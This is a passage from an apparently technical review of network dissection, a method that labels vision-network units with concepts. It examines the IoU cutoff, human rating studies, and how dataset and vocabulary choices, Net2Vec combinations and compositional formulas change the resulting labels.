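Raising the cutoff from 0.035 to 0.045 removes 32% of the detectors and 21% of the unique detectors. The unique count falls less because a concept with several detectors is counted until all of them fall below the cutoff.

The cutoff also changes the kinds of concepts that the layer seems to detect. At a cutoff of 0.095, only textures are left. The best object scores are 0.09, for "tree" and "skyscraper", while one unit scores 0.22 for "zigzagged". The higher texture scores don't necessarily mean that the texture units are more selective, because network dissection scores textures only on the small set of texture photographs, which makes high scores easier to get.

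Some units in deeper layers score much higher. Bau and colleagues show the scores of units they selected, two for each of five objects in three networks trained on places.

| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142, 0.087 | 0.137, 0.115 | 0.070, 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216, 0.193 | 0.203, 0.108 | 0.205, 0.112 |
| Train | 0.293, 0.255 | 0.145, 0.143 | 0.126, 0.058 |
| Plant | 0.126, 0.092 | 0.139, 0.105 | 0.086, 0.068 |
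| Airplane | 0.172, 0.156 | 0.164, 0.144 | 0.150, 0.077 |

All 30 units pass at 0.04, and the unique count treats them all as full detectors.

### Does the ranking of networks depend on the cutoff?

Bau and colleagues say that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable. Zhou and colleagues repeat this claim in the journal paper but give no figure or table to support it.

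In the journal paper, Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold so that each unit kept between 0.25% and 4% of its activations. (They write the upper end as 0.04, the same number as the IoU cutoff.) They found fewer objects when units kept less than 0.5%, and more units matched general concepts such as colours when units kept more. For example, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both matched "brown" best when they kept enough activations. These results support using a strict activation threshold but don't show what happens to the ranking at another IoU cutoff.

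VGG has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet at the 0.04 cutoff, but the table of selected units gives some reason to doubt that this order would hold at a higher one. At 0.10, all ten GoogLeNet units in the table would still pass, but only four of the ten VGG units would. Ten hand-picked units per network can't settle the question, especially since the GoogLeNet units come from two different layers. Still, a higher cutoff could reverse the order if VGG has many units just above 0.04 and GoogLeNet has fewer but stronger ones.

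The mix of categories could have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues found that self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks such as reassembling a scrambled image, have many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. In the conv3 list, a higher cutoff removes objects faster than textures. If the same happens in conv5, a strict cutoff would favour self-supervised networks over networks trained on labelled images.

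Anyone who has the results files could test this by recounting the detectors at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. They wouldn't need to run the networks again, because the IoU scores don't depend on the cutoff.

### The best of 1,197 scores

A random mask usually scores far below the cutoff for any one concept, but the highest of 1,197 scores is more likely to pass it by luck. Suppose a unit that responds to nothing in particular has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing 0.04 for any given concept. If the concepts were independent, it would have a 70% chance of passing for at least one of them. To lower this to 5%, the chance for each concept would have to be about 1 in 23,000.

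The real effect is smaller because the concepts aren't independent. For example, cat pixels are often leg pixels too. In the conv3 list, 203 of the 384 units score 0.02 or less even when matched with the best of 1,197 concepts, which suggests that units rarely pass the cutoff by chance.

Luck probably matters most for concepts with few images, because a unit needs to match only a handful of photographs. In the conv3 list, unit 257 passes the cutoff as a detector for the scene "ball pit", with an IoU of 0.04. A conv3 unit has a theoretical receptive field only 99 pixels wide, so it probably can't recognise a ball pit. It may instead respond to dense patches of round, colourful shapes, which are common in photographs of ball pits.

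Choosing the concept with the highest score also makes that score too high, because the winning concept's labels match the unit partly by chance. It would be fairer to choose the name on half of the images and compute the score on the other half.

In the rotation experiment, random mixtures of AlexNet's conv5 units gave 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units. The mixtures could also match any of the 1,197 concepts, so choosing the best score can't explain most of the original detectors, although it might explain some of the fifth that remained.

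### The Mechanical Turk study

The researchers tested whether people agree with the labels by showing the labels to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For units in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on places, the researchers compared each unit's dissection label with a phrase written by a person.

1. Raters judged whether the description that earlier raters had given a unit was valid. If they accepted it, the unit counted as "interpretable" and stayed in the study. This left 882 of the 1,376 units.
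2. For each remaining unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, together with a phrase. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches.

The phrase was either the human description or the dissection label. Zhou and colleagues mixed the two at random and didn't tell raters where a phrase came from.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
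|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Dissection label rated descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Human label rated descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

Bau and colleagues describe the labels as comparable to human descriptions at the highest layer, conv5. This is generous, because raters accepted 138 dissection labels and 176 human ones for the same 194 units in that layer. Over all five layers, they accepted about 58% of the dissection labels and 83% of the human ones.

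The human labels had an advantage because a unit entered the study only if raters had already accepted its human description. Nobody rated the dissection labels of the other 494 units, whose human descriptions had failed. Some of those dissection labels may have been good.

At conv1, raters accepted only about a third of the dissection labels. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of simple colours and textures in Broden. For example, a unit that responds to a diagonal edge has no close match among the concepts.

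### Agreement by category

The journal paper also breaks the results down by category. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of dissection labels that raters accepted, followed after the slash by the percentage of human labels they accepted.

| Category | Units, conv1 to conv5 | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36, 45, 44, 19, 12 | 44 / 92 | 53 / 80 | 55 / 82 | 42 / 84 | 67 / 100 |
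| Texture | 19, 53, 64, 72, 23 | 26 / 68 | 58 / 81 | 42 / 83 | 54 / 81 | 39 / 96 |
| Material | 0, 2, 2, 9, 8 | – | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 89 / 78 | 75 / 100 |
| Part | 0, 0, 13, 17, 16 | – | – | 85 / 92 | 71 / 94 | 75 / 88 |
| Object | 2, 22, 109, 127, 114 | 0 / 50 | 59 / 68 | 57 / 84 | 65 / 83 | 75 / 90 |
| Scene | 0, 4, 15, 14, 21 | – | 50 / 25 | 53 / 67 | 29 / 71 | 86 / 81 |

Some of these percentages are based on very few units. Network dissection scores higher than the human labels in three cells (materials in conv4, and scenes in conv2 and conv5), each time by one unit. The 29% for scenes in conv4 is 4 of 14 units.

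Across all layers, raters accepted about 48% of the dissection labels for texture units, compared with 65% for objects and 76% for parts. In conv5, they accepted only 9 of 23 texture labels, but 22 of the 23 human descriptions for the same units. People could name what those units had in common, but the texture label usually missed it.

In conv4 of the same network, for example, network dissection matched a unit to the texture "chequered", while people called it a "windows" detector. A grid of windows looks much like a chequered pattern. In another case the mismatch went the other way, with dissection giving the label "crosswalk" and people describing "horizontal lines".

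The texture results also show that IoU scores don't mean the same thing in every category. All 13 units in the conv3 list that score 0.10 or more have texture labels, but raters in the study accepted 42% of conv3's texture labels, the lowest rate for any category in that layer. The list and the study may use different AlexNets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a texture label at 0.10 deserves less trust than a part label at 0.06.

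### What the vote leaves out

The vote doesn't show whether 0.04 is a good cutoff. The results are grouped by layer and category but not by IoU, so they can't show whether people accept labels scoring 0.05 less often than labels scoring 0.15. The study also seems to have included units below the cutoff. It covers 114 object units in conv5, whereas the workshop paper counted only 81 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. So the 71% for conv5 is probably an average over both detectors and units below the cutoff.

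Calibrating the cutoff would mean sorting units by score, asking raters whether they agree with the labels in each range, and finding the score below which they reject most labels. Given the results for textures, each category might need its own cutoff.

The 15 patches are also a small sample of a unit's behaviour, and they tend to make the unit look more consistent than it is. If a conv5 unit had ten activations above the threshold in every image where it had any, raters would see fewer than 0.3% of those images. Suppose a unit's 15 strongest patches show dogs, but most of its other strong activations are on cats and horses. Raters would accept "dog" and would have to see many more images to notice the problem.

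Zhou and colleagues found a case like this in a mixture of units from the rotated conv5. Its top patches looked like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU for "head" over all of Broden was lower than that of the best single unit. IoU can therefore reveal a kind of error that the vote misses. A unit that always finds dogs but outlines them badly, however, does better in the vote than on IoU.

Another weakness of a yes-or-no question is that some people tend to say yes. The papers don't mention testing raters with deliberately wrong phrases, which would have shown how often they accept a label that doesn't fit. Without that test, it is hard to say how much better 37% or 71% is than careless guessing.

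Later studies used a task with a correct answer. A participant sees some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and a tendency to agree doesn't raise the score. One study used this task to collect human scores for 767 units in nine networks, at a cost of at least $12,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, then replaced the participants with a program that compares images by similarity. For individual units, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 they estimated given the noise in the human data.

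They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks with better classification performance tended to have units that were less interpretable. Zhou and colleagues had found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to produce features that worked better for classifying other image collections. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns the average unit and the second concerns a count that can grow with layer width. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the supervised and self-supervised networks also formed two clusters, which could account for much of the correlation.

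The forced-choice task doesn't involve labels, so it can't replace the vote on them. A unit that responds to white ellipsoids could get a perfect score even if network dissection labeled it an airplane detector.

### Using the labels for mixtures of units

Some researchers now use network dissection to name directions, which are weighted combinations of units, as well as single units. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) search a layer for directions that correspond to concepts. Their method learns without labels, so the directions have no names at first.

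Each direction has a detector, which computes a weighted sum of the units' activations at each map location and subtracts a threshold. A positive result means that the concept is probably present. Doumanoglou and colleagues then name each detector with an expanded version of network dissection, which they call a "best-effort approach". They note that the limits of the annotations may put methods that learn without labels at a disadvantage.

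A cutoff of 0.04 would need rethinking for detectors like these. The method learns their thresholds, so they can mark more or less than the 0.5% of pixels that a unit marks in the original procedure. A detector that marked 5% of pixels at random would have an average IoU above 0.04 for any concept that covers more than about 17% of the pixels.

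## How the choice of images and vocabulary changes the result

Network dissection can only name a unit with a word in Broden, and it scores that word only on Broden's photographs. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the original paper and planned to add more kinds of concepts. Others have since dissected the same network with different images, and some have replaced the hand-drawn labels with labels from segmentation networks.

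### Gaps in the vocabulary

Broden's six categories do not include shapes, actions or written text, all of which a unit might respond to. A unit that responds to curves therefore has no label to match, and one that responds to people running could match "person" at best. Labels for objects that carry text, such as "signboard", come close to covering written text.

Some labels are also too broad. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, while Broden labels them all "dog". If poodles made up 3% of the dog pixels in Broden, a unit that marked exactly the poodle pixels would score 0.03 for "dog" and wouldn't count as a detector.

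When the vocabulary lacks the right word for a unit, network dissection can label it with the nearest available word. Bau and colleagues show the dissection label and a person's description for three units from each layer of two AlexNets. Many of the pairs agree, but some don't.

| Network trained on | Layer | Dissection label | Person's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | conv4 | crosswalk | horizontal lines |
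| ImageNet | conv4 | swirly | round |
| ImageNet | conv1 | sky | blue |
| Places | conv1 | veined | green |
| ImageNet | conv2 | woven | yellow |

Broden has no label for horizontal lines or round things, so the closest matches in the top two rows were a striped road crossing and a swirl. In the other three rows, Broden has the word that the person used, but another label scored higher, probably because of the size of the concepts. Colours cover so many pixels that even a perfect detector for an average colour scores only about 0.055. A unit that responds to blue and is most active on skies can easily score higher for "sky", which covers a smaller area.

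### One network, two sets of images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the names given to units depend on the images. They used the NetDissect-Lite code to dissect the last convolutional layer of a scene-classifying ResNet-18 twice, once with only the ADE20K part of Broden (19,733 images) and once with only the Pascal part (10,103 images).

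In both runs, 123 of the layer's 512 units passed the 0.04 cutoff. Of these, 60 got very different labels according to the paper's main text and 69 according to its appendix, so the share is either 49% or 56%.

| Unit | Label and IoU on ADE20K | Label and IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | car, 0.218 | car, 0.156 |
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 435 | runway, 0.071 | airplane, 0.189 |
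| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | television, 0.086 |

Only about a fifth of the 123 units got the same word in both runs. Some of the other differences are just wording, such as "plane" and "airplane", which Broden's merged labels would have removed, but many are different concepts. Of the 11 units that match "bus" on Pascal, two match "autobus" on ADE20K, and the other nine match "car" (twice), "bookcase", "cradle", "field", "shelf", "tent", "washer" and "bridge". The seven units that match "pool table" on ADE20K each match a different word on Pascal: "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "television".

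The count of 123 units also excludes units that passed the cutoff on one set of images and failed on the other. Counting those as changes would make the disagreement larger.

### How the images change a name

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the two image sets show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Even photographs of the same kind of scene differ. Bedroom photographs in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas those in ADE20K show whole bedrooms.

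The activation threshold always keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so the same unit can get different names when a concept covers different shares of the pixels in two datasets. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to dogs and next most strongly to armchairs. If a dog fills a tenth of each image it appears in, dogs cover 1.2% of the pixels in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE20K. Suppose armchairs cover 0.8% in both. The top 0.5% would then fall on dogs in Pascal but mostly on armchairs in ADE20K, so the unit would be named "dog" with Pascal and "armchair" with ADE20K.

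| Images | Mask on dogs | Mask on armchairs | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "armchair" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 0.5% | 0% | 0.42 | 0 | dog |
| ADE20K | 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.10 | 0.53 | armchair |

A unit's mask covers a fixed share of the dataset's pixels, so the unit's label can depend on which images are used. In Pascal, the unit's whole mask falls on dogs. ADE20K has too few dogs to fill the mask, so it covers every dog and also some armchairs, and the unit gets a different label.

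Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the labels changed because some units respond to several unrelated things. Only seven of the 69 units in their appendix scored above 0.04 for both of their labels, so the researchers concluded that this wasn't the cause. But the check can miss such units. The unit in the example responds to both dogs and armchairs, yet it scores 0 for "armchair" on the Pascal images.

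The experiment is also limited because it changes the images and the vocabulary together, as each dataset has its own labels. It doesn't compare two random halves of one dataset, which would show how many labels change by chance, and it covers only one network. Similar instability appeared with another method, which learns a direction in the network's activations for each concept. When directions for 32 concepts were learned from each dataset, the two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction), although each recognized its concept well in its own dataset.

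They advise choosing images that resemble the network's training images, and they propose a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the scene network's final layer and retrained it on the labelled images to copy the network's original predictions. The copy matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how fully explanations based on those images could capture the network's behaviour. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier with photographs similar to its training images.

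### Scores on seven sets of images

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) make a wider comparison. Their method labels each of a unit's five activation ranges with up to three concepts, so its scores can be compared with one another but not with the 0.04 cutoff. The table gives the average IoU for one scene-classifying ResNet-18 with seven sets of images, all labelled by people. The first row covers 512 units, and the others cover 50 units chosen at random.

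| Images | IoU, lowest activation range | IoU, highest activation range |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 0.219 | 0.070 |
| ADE20K with 847 labels | 0.218 | 0.098 |
| Pascal-Context with 459 labels | 0.177 | 0.077 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.152 | 0.078 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.304 | 0.053 |
| Cityscapes | 0.294 | 0.050 |

In the lowest activation range, the same network's average score varies fourfold across datasets. Mapillary Vistas and Cityscapes consist of street photographs, where a few concepts such as road, sky and building cover most of the pixels, so a large mask of weak activations overlaps them easily. These two datasets have the lowest scores in the highest range, perhaps because a network that learned to recognise all kinds of places has many units for things that never appear on a street.

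The first two rows both use ADE20K's validation photographs, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the vocabulary. With the longer list of labels, the average IoU rises from 0.070 to 0.098 in the highest range and doesn't change in the lowest. This suggests that strong activations often fit a specific concept that the shorter list lacks. The units differ between the two rows, but the gain is more than twice the standard error for 50 units, so it probably isn't due to chance alone.

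### A bird classifier that matches "pool table"

La Rosa and Gilpin also tested a network on images unrelated to its task. They took a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species and labelled its 2,048 units using ADE20K's photographs of rooms and streets. The concepts that best matched the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, though neither appears in the network's training images.

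A high IoU doesn't guarantee a sensible name, because every unit has a top range of activations whatever the images show, and some concept has to overlap that range best. La Rosa and Gilpin call the resulting labels hallucinations. Participants in their 100-person study rated how many of the concepts in the labels were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The ADE20K labels averaged 1.51, while labels based on photographs of birds and a list of bird concepts averaged 4.30.

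### Broden+

Labelling new photographs by hand is slow, so researchers turned to segmentation networks, which also need labelled photographs for training. In *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) found Broden's classes too unbalanced for this training and made a cleaner version called Broden+.

- They kept only objects that appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels in total, and parts that appear in at least 20 images.
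- They removed inconsistent objects and parts by hand.
- They merged materials with few examples, such as stone with concrete and clear plastic with opaque plastic, and dropped labels that still had fewer than 50 images.
- They mapped ADE20K's scene names to the 365 names used in Places.

Broden+ has 57,095 images, compared with 63,305 in Broden, and fewer labels in most categories.

| Category | Labels in Broden | Labels in Broden+ |
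|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 365 |
| Object | 584 | 335 |
| Part | 234 | 152 |
| Material | 32 | 26 |
| Texture | 47 | 47 |

Broden+ doesn't include the colours, which a program can compute for any photograph.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give another reason to shorten the list. They trained simple classifiers to recognise Broden's concepts from the features of a ResNet-18 scene network, and compared their performance with the network's own performance on scenes. They used normalised average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks images that contain the concept above images that don't, and which corrects for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. They argue that a concept that is harder to learn than "bathroom" is a doubtful explanation of how a network recognises bathrooms. Part of the gap could come from the number of examples, since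 some concepts had as few as 11 images, while Places365 has about 4,400 per scene.

Xiao and colleagues used Broden+ to train UPerNet, a network that predicts scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures for the same photograph. No photograph has labels of every kind, so at each training step they drew images from one source and updated only the parts of the network that predict the labels that source provides. They ignored unlabelled areas when training on objects and materials, so the network wasn't penalised for detecting wood that nobody had labelled.

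Textures needed a different approach because Broden labels them only for whole images. Xiao and colleagues shrank the texture photographs to about 64 pixels on a side and trained a small branch of the network, which sees only a small area of the image at a time, to predict the texture at every pixel. The branch can then assign different textures to different areas of an ordinary photograph. This could supply the texture labels that Broden lacks for clothes, animals and furniture.

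Broden+ also became a test for other segmentation networks. *Deep Grouping Model for Unified Perceptual Parsing* (2020) used it for both training and evaluation.

### Masks from a segmentation network

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to label the images for dissection. The number of images fell to 36,500, but the vocabulary grew from 1,197 concepts to 1,825. The new vocabulary covers objects, parts, materials and colours, but not scenes or textures.

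The new labels also cover the images more fully. In Broden+, only the 19,142 photographs from OpenSurfaces have material labels. A segmentation network can label wood in every photograph, so Bau and colleagues could compute the IoU for every concept over all the images and drop the rule of skipping images without labels in a concept's category. The photographs also came from the same collection as the dissected network's training images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues later recommended.

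In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the units matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The segmentation network also made it possible to dissect a network that generates pictures of kitchens, because it could label the generated pictures, which nobody could have labelled in advance. In one of the generating network's middle layers, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects.

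However, the segmentation network makes mistakes. Xiao and colleagues list several earlier segmentation networks, which labelled between 71% and 75% of pixels correctly and had a mean IoU between 22% and 41%. Suppose a photograph has 100 pixels of lamp, and the segmentation network finds 70 of them and wrongly marks 30 other pixels as lamp. A unit that marks the lamp perfectly then has an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54, while a unit that makes the same mistakes as the segmentation network has an IoU of 1.

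The network that supplies the labels and the network being tested may make the same mistakes, because both learn from photographs and may use the same shortcuts. If both have learned to associate beds with lamps, they might both detect a lamp that isn't there. Human labels have errors too, but people are less likely to make the same ones as the network being tested.

### Masks for any list of words

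UPerNet can only predict the labels it learned in training. Open-vocabulary segmentation models accept any list of words, because they build on models trained to match images with text. La Rosa and Gilpin used one such model, CAT-Seg, to replace hand-drawn masks in three steps.

1. The user writes a list of concepts, which can be split into groups by level of detail, such as species of birds and parts of birds.
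2. For each group, the model gives every pixel the most likely concept from that group.
3. The program turns the result into one mask per concept and finds the label, up to three concepts long, that has the highest IoU with the unit's activations.

The quality of the masks was checked on ADE20K, which has masks drawn by people, and the model was given the same list of concepts. The table compares the average scores for the 512 units of the scene network.

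| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, model masks | Precision, human | Precision, model | Recall, human | Recall, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.184 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.139 | 0.148 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.183 | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.139 |

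(The paper's main table repeats the model's scores for range 2 in the row for range 3, so the row here uses the appendix.)

The IoU never differs by more than 0.009, which is small compared with the variation between units. Participants in the user study also rated the two sets of labels about equally for the scene network. But the two methods can assign different labels even when their average scores are similar. They shared 91% of their labels in range 2 and only 56% in the highest range, which is closest to what network dissection measures.

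Some of these differences are harmless. For example, one unit matched "CD player" with the human masks and "video player" with the model's. Others are errors by the model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. The model's higher IoU in the highest range therefore shows only that the units' activations overlap slightly more with its masks than with the human ones, not that its names are better.

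The choice of segmentation model also affects IoU. Across five models, the average IoU in the highest range was between 0.064 and 0.082. In the lowest range, it was between 0.202 and 0.226 for four of the models and 0.112 for the fifth, MasQCLIP. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute MasQCLIP's lower score to its extra "background" label.

The method's main advantage is that users can add missing words to the vocabulary. One unit in the scene network seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no label for either, so the unit matched "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After the researchers added the missing words and generated new masks, the unit's label included them and the IoU rose. A wrong guess does little harm to the unit's label, because the program uses a new word only if it improves the overlap.

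The method still has limits, several of which affect the same concepts that Broden handles badly.

- The model has to give every pixel some word from the list. If the right word is missing, it picks a wrong one, and the mask for that word gets worse. Adding "background" or "other" helps only with some models.
- Adding a word can change the masks of the other words in its group, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.
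- Words at different levels, such as "animal" and "cat", compete for the same pixels if they are in one group.
- The models learned from phrases like "a photo of a cat", which suit objects better than patterns. Textures therefore remain difficult.
- The model has to hold a score for every word at every pixel. With 10,000 words and a 224×224 image, that is about 500 million numbers, or 2 GB for one image at four bytes each.

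### Broden in recent work

Researchers still use the original Broden with its human masks, but often only part of it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, excluded any object that appeared in fewer than 150 images or covered less than 1% of the image area, which left 148 of Broden's 584 objects. The minimum of 150 images matches their experiment, which used 50 images with the concept for training and 100 for testing.

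In one study, researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use a network's activations to tell whether an image contains a concept. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained a normal probe and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe with those false positives as its examples of "horse", so its training images contained no horses. Across the 148 concepts, these second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing.

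Broden's photographs of a concept share a lot besides the concept, probably including typical backgrounds. A probe trained only to detect whether a horse is present can use the field around it. Network dissection has less of this problem with objects, because its IoU counts only the horse's pixels as correct, so responding to the field doesn't raise a unit's score for "horse". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, so the background counts as much as anything else.

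## One label per unit, and combinations of concepts or units

Network dissection labels each unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and it scores each concept against one unit at a time. This scoring is based on the assumptions that a unit represents only one concept and that one unit is enough to represent a concept. Both assumptions can be false in a network that works well, and if either is false, the scores are low.

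### A unit that responds to two objects

Suppose the probe images have 1,000,000 pixels in total, so the activation threshold lets a unit mark about 5,000 of them. Horses cover 2,500 pixels and sinks cover another 2,500. One unit marks 2,250 pixels of horse, 2,250 pixels of sink and 500 pixels of other things.

| Concept | Shared pixels | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 2,250 | 5,250 | 0.43 |
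| sink | 2,250 | 5,250 | 0.43 |
| horse or sink | 4,500 | 5,500 | 0.82 |

Network dissection would label this unit "horse" or "sink" with a score of 0.43. The results file lists only one object per unit, so the other object wouldn't appear in it.

The more objects a unit marks, the lower its score with each one. A unit that perfectly marked eight equally large objects would score 0.125 with each. With 25 objects, it would score exactly 0.04 with each, so it wouldn't count as a detector even though it marked all of them perfectly.

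The same thing can happen to a weak unit near the cutoff. If the unit marked only 225 pixels of horse and 225 of sink, it would score 0.031 with each and fail. Its score with "horse or sink" would be 450/9,550, or 0.047, which passes.

A unit's IoU with "A or B" is never higher than the sum of its IoUs with A and with B. The pixels that the unit shares with "A or B" can't outnumber those it shares with A plus those it shares with B, and the union of the unit's pixels with "A or B" is at least as large as their union with either concept alone.

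Combinations with "and" have no such limit. The unit that marked exactly the legs of cats scored only 0.15 with "cat" and 0.05 with "leg", but it would score 1 with "cat and leg".

### Combining all the units in a layer

A layer has a few hundred or a few thousand units, and a network may need to distinguish more things than that. If so, at least some concepts have to be spread over several units. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) tested how far this is true by learning a combination of units for each concept in Broden. Its main test used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 682 concepts with pixel labels, which leaves out scenes and textures.

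For each concept and layer, the method works as follows.

1. Apply each unit's own top 0.5% threshold to its activation map, so that every map location is either 1 (active) or 0.
2. Give each unit a weight, and at each location add up the weights of the active units.
3. Put the sum z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Mark the location if the result is above one half, which means that the sum is positive.
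4. Compare the result with the concept's label mask and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Repeat this for 30 passes through the training images.
5. Compute the IoU on a separate set of validation images.

In symbols, the predicted mask is

M(x; w) = σ(Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k]),

where A_k is the unit's activation map, w_k is its weight, σ is the sigmoid, and the square brackets equal 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.

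Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1.2 for a unit that responds to snouts, 0.8 for one that responds to fur and −1.5 for one that responds to cats. Where the snout and fur units are active, the sum is 2.0 and the sigmoid gives 0.88, so the method marks the location. Where the fur and cat units are active, the sum is −0.7 and the sigmoid gives 0.33, so it leaves the location unmarked. The negative weight lets the combination use the cat unit as evidence against a dog, which no single unit's mask can do.

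The training also has to account for concepts that cover few pixels. If dogs cover 2% of the pixels, a mask that marks nothing is correct on 98% of them. Fong and Vedaldi therefore weight the error on dog pixels by 0.98 and the error on other pixels by 0.02.

Using a single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. They chose the best unit for each concept on the training images and scored it on the validation images too. In a second test, classification, the weights combine each unit's average activation to predict whether an image contains the concept. The table shows how often the learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit.

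| Layer | Concepts, segmentation | Concepts, classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations of units often improved performance over single units two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones. Even for colours, the improvement was up to fourfold.

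Some of this gain probably comes from larger masks, since a combination of units can mark more than 0.5% of pixels and so cover more of a colour. Consistent with this, segmentation performance in conv5 peaked with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

The remaining concepts, about a quarter of them in conv5, aren't good evidence for the single-unit assumption. The learned weights could always have copied the best single unit, so a combination that does worse means the training went wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these concepts had only 10 to 100 training images, which led to overfitting, or covered less than 1% of an image on average.

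A bigger limitation is that both scores count only images that contain the concept. If a combination for "dog" also marked every sheep, its score would not fall for photographs that show only sheep. The scores for one unit and for a combination can still be compared with each other, but not with network dissection's IoUs, and they are weak evidence of how selective a combination is.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts had the same best unit. This reverses network dissection's search, which finds the best concept for each unit. In conv1, about 15% of the units were each the best for at least 20 concepts, while in most layers many units were not the best for any concept. Some concepts had to share a best unit in conv1, where there were 10.7 concepts for every unit. But sharing also happened in conv5, where unit 66 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

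They concluded that most concepts need several units, that many units help to encode several concepts, and that studying units one at a time favours cases that are easy to interpret but not typical. They still found some use for single-unit scores. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, units with a higher IoU for the concept also tended to have a larger positive weight in the combination, compared with only 47% in conv1.

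Researchers still compare new methods with both approaches. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares its method with network dissection's single units, Net2Vec's full combination of units, and a version of that combination limited to 16 units.

### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the single unit and gave up the single concept. They describe a unit with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and score the formula's mask against the unit's activation mask by IoU. The operators work pixel by pixel:

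- A OR B covers the pixels that have either label.
- A AND B covers the pixels that have both.
- A AND NOT B covers the pixels that have the first label but not the second.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using ADE20K photographs and 1,105 concepts from Broden. It kept network dissection's threshold, which selects the top 0.5% of each unit's activations.

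There are too many formulas to try them all, so "Compositional Explanations of Neurons" uses beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the most promising at each step.

1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best. These formulas are the beam.
2. Extend each formula in the beam with every concept, using each operator. This gives about 10 × 1,105 × 3, or 33,000, new formulas.
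3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

With formulas limited to one concept, the method is the same as network dissection, and the average IoU was 0.059. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average to 0.099, a 68% increase. Longer formulas added little.

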